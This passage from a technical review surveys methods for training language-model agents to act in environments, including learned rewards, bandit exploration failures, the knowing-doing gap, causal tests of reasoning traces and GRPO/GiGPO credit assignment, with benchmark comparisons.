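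TWOSOME also needed less hardware than GLAM. It froze the language model's own weights and trained a small set of added weights, about 4.2 million for the policy, on a single GPU, whereas each GLAM run with the 780-million-parameter model used eight. TWOSOME needed 10,000 steps on one of the two recipes and 80,000 on the other, while an ordinary PPO agent settled on a worse policy, even after more than 500,000 steps on the harder one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that training a small PPO agent from scratch takes far less time and computation, despite the additional steps.

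### Using the language model as a source of rewards

That cost suggests having the language model judge progress while a small network does the acting. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, showed a model pairs of observations and asked which one was closer to the goal. They then trained a reward function r to agree with the answers, using the formula

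P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂)))

If r is 2 for one observation and 1 for the other, the formula predicts that the model prefers the first 73% of the time. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent was then trained with r as its only reward.

This worked on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. When GPT-4o chose the actions itself, it did as well only on the web tasks, even though it had elaborate prompts and was a stronger model than those that supplied the rewards. GPT-4o also did poorly when it had to pick which of two observations would follow an action. A model may therefore recognize progress without being able to predict what its actions will do.

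The comparison is about how best to use a language model with fixed weights. It isn't evidence against GLAM, because the small agents had trained in each environment and GPT-4o had not.

Learned rewards address GLAM's difficulty with doors. In a grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the learned reward increased when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained on this reward learned the task in far fewer steps than one rewarded only at the goal.

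The method reintroduces the risk that the reward is wrong. In a NetHack exploration experiment, performance collapsed when Klissarov and colleagues collected all the preferences before training began, probably because the changing policy reached situations that the comparisons hadn't covered. Performance was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation, since one observation can't show that the agent is going in circles.

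They also compared how two kinds of further training affected a model's other abilities. The vision-language model PaliGemma gave poor rewards for one robot task, and the agent trained on them succeeded only 15% of the time. Training PaliGemma on roughly 100 captioned images of the task improved the agent considerably and barely changed PaliGemma's scores on general tests. When PaliGemma was instead trained directly to imitate expert robot actions, it lost most of its earlier abilities. TWOSOME's agents, however, kept almost the same scores on four language tests after being trained as policies, perhaps because their commands were ordinary English and most of the weights stayed frozen.

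### Supervised training on optimal decisions

Trial and error is unacceptable in some settings, such as choosing treatments for patients. For such settings, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, trained a language model on records of optimal decisions. In their main test, a system with ten energy levels can either charge for a small penalty or work for a reward that grows with its stored energy. Each action takes effect with a probability that varies by task. The model receives two optimal episodes from a new task as input and then chooses its own actions.

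The next table shows how far the total reward fell short of the optimum. The trained model had learned from 3,200 other tasks of this kind.

| Decisions per episode | Random | Examples in the prompt only | Examples plus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

Over 15 decisions, the untrained model was hardly better than random, even with two perfect examples to copy. Training removed about two thirds of its shortfall. The trained model also did well on tasks where actions failed more often than in any training task.

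These results don't contradict GLAM's advantage over cloning, because Zhang and colleagues compared their model mainly with other ways of learning from examples, not with an agent trained on rewards. Their method also needs a source of optimal decisions, which they could compute exactly because the tasks were small. When they replaced the two examples in the prompt with random play, the shortfall over five decisions rose from 3% to about 20%. In most environments where language models act, nobody can compute the optimal action, and a reward for success is much easier to supply.

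## Correct reasoning followed by wrong actions in bandits and games

GLAM's agent wrote nothing before it acted. An agent that reasons first can also fail by working out the right choice and then making a different one. Multi-armed bandits are good for testing this because they are simple enough for a program to check both the reasoning and the action.

### What a bandit tests

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. In the version below, the agent presses one of several colored buttons and receives a random reward that depends on the button. Its presses never change the buttons and each reward arrives immediately, so the agent doesn't have to track a changing state or work out which earlier action earned a reward. The agent only has to balance exploration (pressing a button to learn its average reward) against exploitation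 (pressing the button with the highest average reward so far).

A greedy agent, which only exploits, can get stuck on the worse button. Suppose red gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, blue gives 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give 0. The agent presses each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, red gives 1 and blue gives 0, so the agent chooses red next. Red's average will drift down toward 0.4, but it will always stay above blue's 0 because red has already given a reward, so the agent never presses blue again. In an episode of 50 presses, it earns an expected 0.2 less on each of the remaining 48 than it would by pressing blue, or 9.6 less in total. This shortfall against always pressing the best button is called regret.

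The standard remedy is the UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm, which RAP's search formula adapts to trees. It presses the button with the highest value of

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed this button. After the first two presses, red scores 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 and blue 1.18, so UCB also presses red. Say red then pays 1 and, on the next press, 0. Red now averages 0.67 over three presses and scores 1.63, while blue's score has risen to 1.67, so UCB gives blue a second chance. A button with no presses has an infinite score, which means that UCB tries every button before it repeats any.

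### Greediness and copying

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of open models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on such bandits. Each bandit had 5, 10 or 20 buttons, and the model got 50 presses. The prompt listed every past press and its reward, and included an instruction to reason briefly and then choose a button.

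The most widespread failure was greediness. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. They did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten presses, and did not catch up later even when given 100. Without written reasoning, all three sizes tried only about 25%. Each button's true average came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of four random buttons yields about 1.0 per press on average, compared with about 1.5 for the best of all ten.

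Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern. With 20 buttons, the highest coverage was 65% for Llama 3 and 35% for Qwen2.5. The wording of the task also mattered. The largest Gemma model tried almost 90% of ten options when they were named with numbers instead of colors.

A second failure was frequency bias, the tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, and measured how often each model chose it even though another had given higher rewards. The 2-billion-parameter model chose it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model, which mostly chose the button with the highest rewards so far.

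### The knowing-doing gap

To measure the third failure, the researchers told the largest model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every button's score and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the computed scores ranked the right button first. They report that this happened in 87% of cases, though their published breakdown adds up to 90%. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the right button only 24% of the time. It made the greedy choice 64% of the time and some other choice 12% of the time.

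In the 64% figure, a press counts as greedy if the button has the highest score among those already tried but not the highest score overall. Once the agent has tried every button, no press can meet this definition, so all the greedy errors happened while some button was untried and still had an infinite score. An agent that never tries the last button repeats the error on every remaining press.

In one sample response with this error, the model, which had pressed blue four times and green seven times, gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and chose it. It explained that the untried buttons were "highly prioritized for exploration", but that green's score was high enough to deserve another try.

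In this example, the model acted on its written conclusion, but it had drawn the wrong conclusion from the scores. The grading program checked only the scores, so it would have counted the reasoning as correct. Schmied and colleagues don't report how many of the errors took this form. They also tried prompts stating that an infinite score beats any other, and the results were similar.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

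Their remedy was to train the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models with PPO's clipped objective. GLAM used PPO to adjust the probability of a command, while here the trained "action" is the whole reply:

log π(reply | prompt) = Σ log P(reasoning tokens) + Σ log P(command tokens)

When a press turns out better than expected, training makes both the reasoning and the command more likely, even if the reasoning played no part in the choice. The reasoning can therefore become generic during training. A reply with no valid command received a penalty of 5, and another term kept the model close to its original version.

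After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. In histories with up to ten repetitions, it copied the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied heavily after many repetitions. Its regret fell. The evidence for the 9-billion-parameter model is mixed. The main text reports lower regret after training, but in one comparison noted in the appendix, the untrained version did better. Schmied and colleagues suggest that exploration can lose more reward than it gains within 50 presses.

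Rewarding exploration directly had a larger effect. A bonus of 1 for each untried button raised coverage to 70%, compared with 50% for ordinary training and 100% for UCB. Making the agent try every button at the start also helped all the models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, the 2025 version of the study, adds that the largest Gemma model then came close to UCB without any training. These models could evidently choose well among buttons they had tried, and their main weakness was gathering information.

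According to the abstract, training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence for this is indirect. The training results are for the smaller models, but the researchers measured the gap only in the largest one because the smaller ones had trouble computing the scores.

Written reasoning was important when the model learned from rewards. Without it, the trained model barely matched an untrained model that reasoned. When the smallest model instead learned by behavioral cloning from 32,000 episodes of UCB play, it did about as well as UCB, with or without written reasoning, because UCB supplies a nearly ideal action at every step.

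In tic-tac-toe, where moves change the state, the smallest model played against a random opponent and against Monte Carlo tree search, which plays optimally. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. When the prompt listed the legal moves, training raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.75 against the random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against the tree search. Without that list, the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent.

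All these models date from 2024, and the researchers left larger models to future work. The strongest models of 2026 explore well enough to discover the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games, so the percentages above don't apply to them.

### How much to reason before acting

Allowing more tokens for reasoning improved results in the bandit. Results were poor with a limit of 16 or 64 tokens per press, and doubling the usual limit of 256 brought the trained 2-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter one. Total token use grows with the number of presses, so 50 presses at 500 tokens each use 25,000 tokens.

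In longer tasks, an agent can reason at the expense of looking. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They studied 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software issues, and describe three patterns:

- In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps writing longer plans and carries out little of them.
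- In "rogue actions", it issues several dependent commands at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In "premature disengagement", it stops because it predicts that the problem is solved or unsolvable, without checking.

A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the fix had worked. Its scores agreed well with those of four experts on a sample of 20 attempts. Models trained to reason scored nearly three times as high as other models, and higher scores were associated with fewer solved issues.

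This correlation doesn't show that long reasoning causes failure. A hard issue could lead an agent both to write more plans and to fail, and giving up without checking is close to a failure by definition. OpenAI's o1 model did better with more reasoning, solving 29.1% of issues at high effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400.

The overthinking score can help choose between attempts. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, which solved 27.3% of the issues for $800. Picking one of the two at random would have solved about 21%. Choosing among three attempts solved 30.3%, slightly more than one high-effort run, and cost about 15% less.

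Reasoning gives an agent no new observations, so *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) proposes giving web agents more steps in the environment instead of longer thoughts before each step. Extra steps let an agent explore, go back from a bad page and change its plan within one attempt. An agent won't necessarily use the extra steps well, so the method, TTI, trains it by reinforcement learning and adjusts episode length during training.

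Agents also differ in when they plan. ReAct's prompts for question answering call for a thought before every action, and GLAM's agent never wrote one. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) gives a rule for the cases in between, which is to plan when

expected improvement > cost of the computation + harm from unstable plans

The last term covers the noise that constant replanning adds. For example, an agent that makes a new plan at every step might keep switching between two equally good routes and finish neither. Replanning helps little while an agent is walking toward a key it can see, but it helps a lot if the door turns out to be locked. Agents trained with this approach learned to make a plan, carry it out and replan only when necessary, and they outperformed agents that did not plan. The paper also notes that on BALROG, a hard set of games, reasoning before each action had brought only marginal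 gains over acting immediately.

### Replacing the reasoning before an action

None of this shows whether a particular trace determined the action that followed. Bhambri and colleagues altered the thoughts in the prompt's examples, but the outcome also depended on how similar those examples were to the task. In 2026, several groups instead edited the agent's own trace and checked whether its next action changed.

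In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a task in which an agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. The agent sees the state of each lock at the start. After every second command, a background job flips one lock and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. If a file starts unlocked and its lock flips once, the agent has to infer that the file is now locked.

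When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first. To find the cause, an experiment stopped the agent at 400 points and varied the text just before its command. The table shows the share of attempts that broke the rule against moving or deleting locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
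|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's state | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each figure is based on 25 to 128 attempts, so only the large differences are reliable. The results with dots show that extra text alone does not help. The results with the accurate table resemble the knowing-doing gap, since both models often moved files that the table listed as locked. An accurate table was not enough without a step that connected the state to the permitted commands.

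The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in the 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 of them when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The action apparently followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do, even when the stated facts no longer supported it. The Gemma model's choice of green fits this pattern.

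When the lock had flipped since the agent last saw its state, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested keeping old reasoning in the prompt, which seemed important in ARC-AGI-3. In eight-turn episodes, it made almost no difference to an agent that reasoned afresh each turn. In sixteen-turn episodes, it lowered Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. The benefit may grow with task length, and it is probably larger when the program deletes old observations, which the program in this test never did. Old reasoning can also mislead the model. When an old note described a file as unlocked but a later change had locked it, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases if it acted without new reasoning, compared with 10 when the notes were absent.

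### When the choice is made

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, to fetch a key and pass through a door in a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. In a typical decision, the preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so the second half did not affect the choice.

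Up to that point, the text strongly influenced the model's choice. When given the beginning of a trace from a different decision, the model assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the direction from that trace and 0.13 to 0.17 to the original direction. Adding one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct always changed its choice if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the sentence changed the choice 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases.

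The model also answered separate questions about the grid. In three cases, it had chosen a direction that it correctly said was blocked. In a more systematic count, its preference switched from a best move to a worse one at 161 points, and at 66 of them all its answers about the current state stayed correct. Wrong answers about the state can't explain those 66 errors, although a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect the information it used to choose a move.

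### Lookahead that does not affect the move

In board games, a trace often contains something like a search tree, with possible moves, replies and counter-replies. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of the trace affect the model's choice of move in four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. The researchers deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose again.

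Deleting the final paragraphs, which confirm the decision, changed at most 2.1% of moves. Also deleting everything about the chosen move changed 32%, 39% or 60% of moves, depending on the model, while deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed almost none. Restoring the paragraphs that considered only the chosen move and its immediate consequences brought the rate of changed moves below 5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

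One possible explanation is that a paragraph about the move itself already contained the conclusion of the deeper analysis, but a second test makes this less likely. The researchers predicted each move from the positions in the trace with two formulas, one that scored only the position right after the move and one that also used later positions. The first formula predicted better for every model they fitted. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model predicts them unreliably. This would agree with WebDreamer, which got its best results when looking only one step ahead.

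### Training a model to resist wrong reasoning

If actions follow the reasoning trace, an error in the trace can produce a wrong action. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-8B an expert's action and a worse alternative in ALFWorld, and planted a plausible argument for the worse one. The model followed the argument 81.75% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to pick the expert's action from such pairs, with no reward for the wording of its reasoning. After this training, it followed planted arguments 28.25% of the time.

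The trained model chose correctly in 86.5% of cases when it reasoned freely and in 80.75% when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning helped, but most of the model's correct choices didn't depend on it. Adding this training before imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning raised final success from 94.3% to 96.2% on ALFWorld and from 39.5% to 42.8% on WebShop.

### Robots that write reasoning

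Results for robots conflict. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a robot policy that reads an instruction, writes reasoning and then moves. When the instruction named the wrong object, replacing the policy's reasoning with a correct version recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success. Putting the wrong object into the reasoning after a correct instruction lowered success by 20.8 points.

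*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports almost no such control in another policy, DeepThinkVLA. Its experiments reversed claims in the reasoning, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and measured how close the gripper came to its target. The largest average change in that distance was 1.3 millimeters, too small to distinguish from chance. Reversing the chosen action altered fewer gripper commands than replacing the reasoning with gibberish did. The policy's movements were somewhat sensitive to whether the reasoning was normal text, but they did not follow its meaning.

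## Crediting single steps in long episodes (GRPO and GiGPO)

GLAM's training adjusted the probabilities of six listed commands, so it left out any reasoning the agent writes before acting. Lists are also slow to score and can't include free-form actions such as search queries. Most later work therefore trains on every token of the model's reply, including its thoughts, as the bandit experiments did. The model writes the thought and the command inside separate tags, and a program extracts the command.

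Malformed commands then become possible again, so training usually penalizes them. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each invalid command, and the agent lost its turn.

A harder problem is credit assignment, or working out which actions caused an episode's success or failure. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that an ALFWorld episode can run to 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens. The only reward may come at the end.

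### The group as a baseline

PPO measures an outcome against the prediction of a value function, which usually means training a second large network alongside the policy. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning called *DeepSeekMath*, does without one. The value of a starting state is the average return the policy gets from there, so one can estimate it by running the policy several times on the same task. With N episodes and returns R₁ to R_N, the advantage of episode i is

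advantageᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the N returns) / standard deviation of the N returns

Including the episode's own return in the mean hardly matters. The difference between the return and the mean is (N − 1)/N times what it would be if the mean covered only the other episodes, and that factor is the same for every episode. Dividing by the standard deviation puts tasks with different spreads of returns on one scale. GRPO then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

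Suppose an agent attempts the washed-apple task four times, with returns of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each return differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (If all four returns were equal, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the agent nothing about the task.)

Every token in an episode gets that episode's advantage. Suppose that in episode 1 the agent picked up the apple, carried it to a cabinet for no reason, came back, and then went to the sink. The trip to the cabinet gets +1, just like washing the apple. The agent picked up the apple in all four episodes, so that action gets two positive and two negative advantages, and the updates roughly cancel. But the agent went to the cabinet only in episode 1, so no other episode offsets that +1.

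Over many groups, pointless trips would also occur in failed episodes, so their average credit would be about right. The problem with GRPO's credit is mainly noise, which increases with episode length. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 47 methods related to credit assignment, Zhang (2026) estimates that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns. An agent that takes ten times as many turns would need about ten times as many episodes for an equally reliable update.

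### Comparing actions taken from the same state

One could reduce the noise by returning to each state and trying several actions from it, but that would multiply the number of episodes. Feng and colleagues noticed that the episodes in a group already contain many such comparisons. They all start from the same state, and agents often revisit the same room or web page. Their method, GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), works as follows:

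1. The agent plays a group of episodes on one task, and the program computes each episode's advantage as GRPO does.
2. The program searches all the episodes for states that occur more than once, and collects the actions that the agent took from each one.
3. For each of these actions, it computes the discounted return from that point on.
4. It subtracts the mean return for that state and, in one version, divides by the standard deviation. The result is the step-level advantage.
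5. It adds the step-level advantage to the episode-level one, with a weight of 1, and updates the model with the sum.

In the apple example, the shared state is the agent standing at the countertop with the unwashed apple in its hand. This state occurs twice in episode 1, before and after the trip to the cabinet, and once in each of the other episodes. Going straight to the sink leads to the reward on the fifth action, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the return is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. Going to the cabinet first delays the reward by two actions, so the return is 0.95⁶, or 0.74.

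| Episode | Action from the shared state | Discounted return | Step-level advantage | Episode-level advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first visit | Go to cabinet | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 1, second visit | Go to sink | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 2 | Go to fridge | 0 | −1.22 | −1 | −2.22 |
| 3 | Go to microwave | 0 | −1.22 | −1 | −2.22 |
| 4 | Go to sink | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.88 |

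GiGPO ranks the sink above the cabinet, which GRPO could not do, but the mistake still gets positive credit. The agent recovered and finished the task, so only the discount separates the two actions, and the difference is small. If the detour had lasted 20 actions instead of two, its step-level advantage would have been −0.25, but the sum would still have been positive. GiGPO can strongly discourage a detour only if the agent also took it in episodes that failed.

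The method also goes no further than the turn, so the thought and the command in a reply still share one advantage.

### When there is nothing to compare

If a state occurs only once in a group, its single return equals the mean, so the step-level advantage is zero. If no state recurs, GiGPO becomes GRPO.

This was not a problem in ALFWorld. Feng and colleagues found that fewer than 35% of the distinct states in a group occurred only once, at any point in training. Early on, more than a fifth of the states occurred ten times or more, mostly because the untrained agent went in circles or repeated invalid commands, so some of GiGPO's early information comes from these mistakes. Late in training, most states occurred six to eight times. Each group had eight episodes, so the agent was by then following much the same route in each.

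Recurring states would be much rarer on a live website, where an advertisement or a clock can make two visits to the same page look different. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states approximately. *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups states whose text is more than 90% similar.

Grouping states by matching text can also put different situations together. The ALFWorld experiments in *Back to the Definition* (2026) treat two states as the same if the environment's text is identical. But that text is only an observation, and it may leave out something important, such as which cupboards the agent has already searched. An agent that has ruled out five cupboards is closer to finding the apple than one that has just arrived, so comparing their returns is a poor way to judge the action each chose. A later method, HGPO, considers the preceding history when grouping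 states, which *AdaStep* (2026) describes as a way to reduce bias in the step-level advantages.

### GiGPO's results

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, and averaged the results of three training runs. The first three rows of the table show results obtained without training.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
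|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| ReAct | 12.8% | 11.3% | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Reflexion | 21.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, divided by standard deviation | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, not divided | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

Training of any kind helped far more than prompting. The small model completed few ALFWorld tasks before training, but after GiGPO training it did much better than GPT-4o (48.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.3%), which were only prompted.

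GiGPO's two versions beat GRPO by about 13 to 14 percentage points on ALFWorld and 7 to 11 on WebShop, and add about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. GRPO's advantage over PPO is less clear. GRPO did much better on ALFWorld with the small model, but PPO was slightly ahead in both environments with the larger one. GRPO saves memory by dropping the value function, but these results don't show that this also produces a better agent.

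Success fell substantially on every kind of task when the episode-level advantages were removed. Removing the step-level advantages lowered success most on WebShop and on the harder household tasks, such as those with two objects.

Dividing by the standard deviation mattered less. It gives very large advantages to rare outcomes. One success among eight episodes gets 2.65, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. Feng and colleagues think this can make training unstable on hard tasks. The version without the division did better on WebShop, two-object tasks and examining objects under a lamp.

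### The whole episode's reward for every step (MS-GRPO)

Dilkes and colleagues' method, MS-GRPO, adds up all the rewards in an episode, normalizes the total within the group, and assigns the result as credit to every token of every step. This is essentially GiGPO without step-level credit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two grid games, with eight training runs for each.

On a small FrozenLake grid without slipping, training raised the average reward from −0.16 to 0.57. An untrained 72-billion-parameter model got 0.38, even though it could write up to 4,096 tokens per move and the trained model only 200. Results were poor and erratic in Snake, where the agent steers a growing snake toward apples and avoids collisions. The average after training was −1.49 and the best run reached 0.45, while a small conventional network trained on the same game scored 4.58.

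Dilkes and colleagues suspect the agent explored too little, and name imprecise credit as another possible cause. The difference between the games fits the second explanation, because a route across a 4 × 4 grid takes only a few moves, leaving few irrelevant ones to reward by accident. However, the games differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't test a version with step-level credit.

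Training also made the best Snake agent less responsive to its instructions. When eating apples cost a point and the prompt described them as poisonous, the trained agent did considerably worse than the untrained model.

### Value functions and process rewards

Other methods estimate the value of a step directly. Zhang describes several that train a value function for whole turns, which suits agents better than PPO's usual token-by-token estimates. ArCHer (2024) learns the value of each complete reply from stored episodes and uses these values as rewards for the tokens in the reply. Turn-PPO treats each turn as one action and computes its advantage from a turn-level value function. VinePPO needs no value network because it generates several continuations from the same point and averages their results. This is easy when the state is only mathematical text, but an agent would have to restore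 its environment every time, a requirement that also limits LATS.

A process reward scores each step instead of only the outcome. SWEET-RL gives the correct answer to the scoring model during training but never to the agent. HCAPO has a language model review a finished episode and consider what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. iStar doesn't use a judge and instead trains a model to prefer successful episodes to failed ones, then derives each turn's reward from the change in that turn's probability.

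Other parts of a training method can matter more than better credit. In Shi, Chen and colleagues' *R3L* (2026), the model diagnoses a failed episode, picks out the turn where it went wrong, and tries again from there. Training ignores the turns before that point, since the two attempts share them, and gives extra weight to successful episodes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ALFWorld success was 92.8%. It fell to 91.4% when training included the shared turns, to 89.4% without the retries, which the credit rule depends on, and to 88.1% without the extra weight on successful episodes.

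Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, gave a separate commercial model the record of an episode and had it estimate the probability that each step had made progress toward the goal. The program compared each probability with the average for that task's group of episodes and added the result to the usual advantage. Unlike GiGPO, this method works for states that occur only once, and it can identify useful steps even when every episode in the group has failed. The scoring cost less than $20 per training run.

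Process rewards can also reinforce the wrong behavior. An untrained WebShop agent usually picks the wrong options and buys the wrong product, so the scoring model gave low scores to choosing options and buying, and high scores to searching and going back. Training on those scores would have taught the agent to browse without buying. Fan and colleagues noticed this in the first batch of episodes, before any update, and changed the program to compare purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

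### Where small trained models stand

Fan and colleagues also ran one of the more careful recent comparisons. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested every method on the same 840 ALFWorld episodes and 500 WebShop requests. The table includes GraphGPO, a successor to GiGPO that links recurring states into a graph.

| Training | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
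|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GRPO with step scores | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO with step scores | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO with step scores | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

GiGPO's 86.3% is very close to the 86.7% that Feng and colleagues reported, so this reproduces their result. Its lead over GRPO on ALFWorld was 20 points, larger than in their paper. The step scores seem to have changed how the agents search. Agents trained with GRPO or GiGPO returned to places they had already visited far more often than they went to new ones, and adding the scores to GRPO reversed this. But on tasks with two objects, adding the scores to GiGPO lowered success from 81.1% to 67.8%. This may be because the model was told in the question not to count returning to a searched place without a reason, and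 fetching a second object often means going back.

Other 2026 methods achieve similar results. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reaches 92.2% on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop with the same small model. Yao and colleagues' method, which compares each new episode with past ones instead of with a group, reaches 87.1% on ALFWorld. They list GiGPO at 86.7%, and the 0.4-point difference is well within the variation between training runs.

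The ranking of the best methods means little, because the same baseline gets very different scores in different papers. For GRPO on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *SHARPO* (2026) reports 70.6%, Feng and colleagues 77.6%, and Shi and colleagues 93.3%. That 23-point range is larger than any gain over GRPO these papers claim with this model. SHARPO's three runs alone had a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. A paper that copies its baselines from earlier work, as *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) does, may therefore be measuring a difference in setup.

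The tests themselves also vary, and many are small:

- *ProAS* (2026) uses 128 ALFWorld tasks, of which only 12 involve examining an object under a lamp, so one of those tasks is worth 8 points in its category. At a success rate of 90%, the margin of error on all 128 is about 5 points either way.
- *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports the best of 31 checkpoints on a test of that size. If all 31 were equally good, with a true rate of 90% and independent errors, the best would still score about 95% by luck.
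- *SGR-OPSD* (2026) avoids this by choosing its checkpoint on separate tasks, but its 274 test tasks are a different set again.
- AdaStep allows 30 steps in WebShop, while the usual limit is 15.

In an informal audit of 41 credit-assignment methods, Zhang found that only 2 came with any measure of variance and none with a comparison at equal compute. Equal compute matters when one method makes extra calls to a judge or replays part of an episode. *GAGPO* (2026) handles the first problem better. It reruns GiGPO with identical settings and changes only the credit rule, which made the step-level advantages less variable and training smoother.

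ALFWorld still separates good methods from bad ones at 1.5 billion parameters, where GRPO trails better methods by 20 points or more in several studies. Somewhat larger models score too close to the maximum to leave much room for improvement. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with 7 billion parameters, plain GRPO reached 93.3% and their own method 94.8%. With the newer Qwen3-4B, the figures were 91.2% and 96.2%. WebShop leaves more room, with the best results around 76%, although that is already above the 60% that expert shoppers reached in the original ReAct comparison. ScienceWorld leaves the most, since none of the methods Shi and colleagues tested there got an average reward much above 0.40. GRPO was within 0.03 of the best method at every model size, so better credit assignment has not yet made much difference on this hardest benchmark.

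## When trained reasoning stops responding to the situation (RAGEN)

GRPO reinforces the thought and the command in a reply together, so a successful episode also rewards whatever thoughts the agent wrote. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects an agent's reasoning over up to 200 rounds of training. In several environments the agents improved at first, then began to write almost the same thought every time, and their performance collapsed. A follow-up study in April 2026 found a less visible failure, in which the thoughts stay varied but no longer depend on the situation.

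### The first study's environments and training

The researchers used four environments:

- In a bandit, the agent makes one choice between two buttons with suggestive names. "Phoenix" always pays 0.15. "Dragon" pays 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average.
- In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box onto a target in a small grid. Solving the puzzle earns 10 points and each move costs 0.1.
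- The other two are FrozenLake, on its slippery setting, and WebShop.

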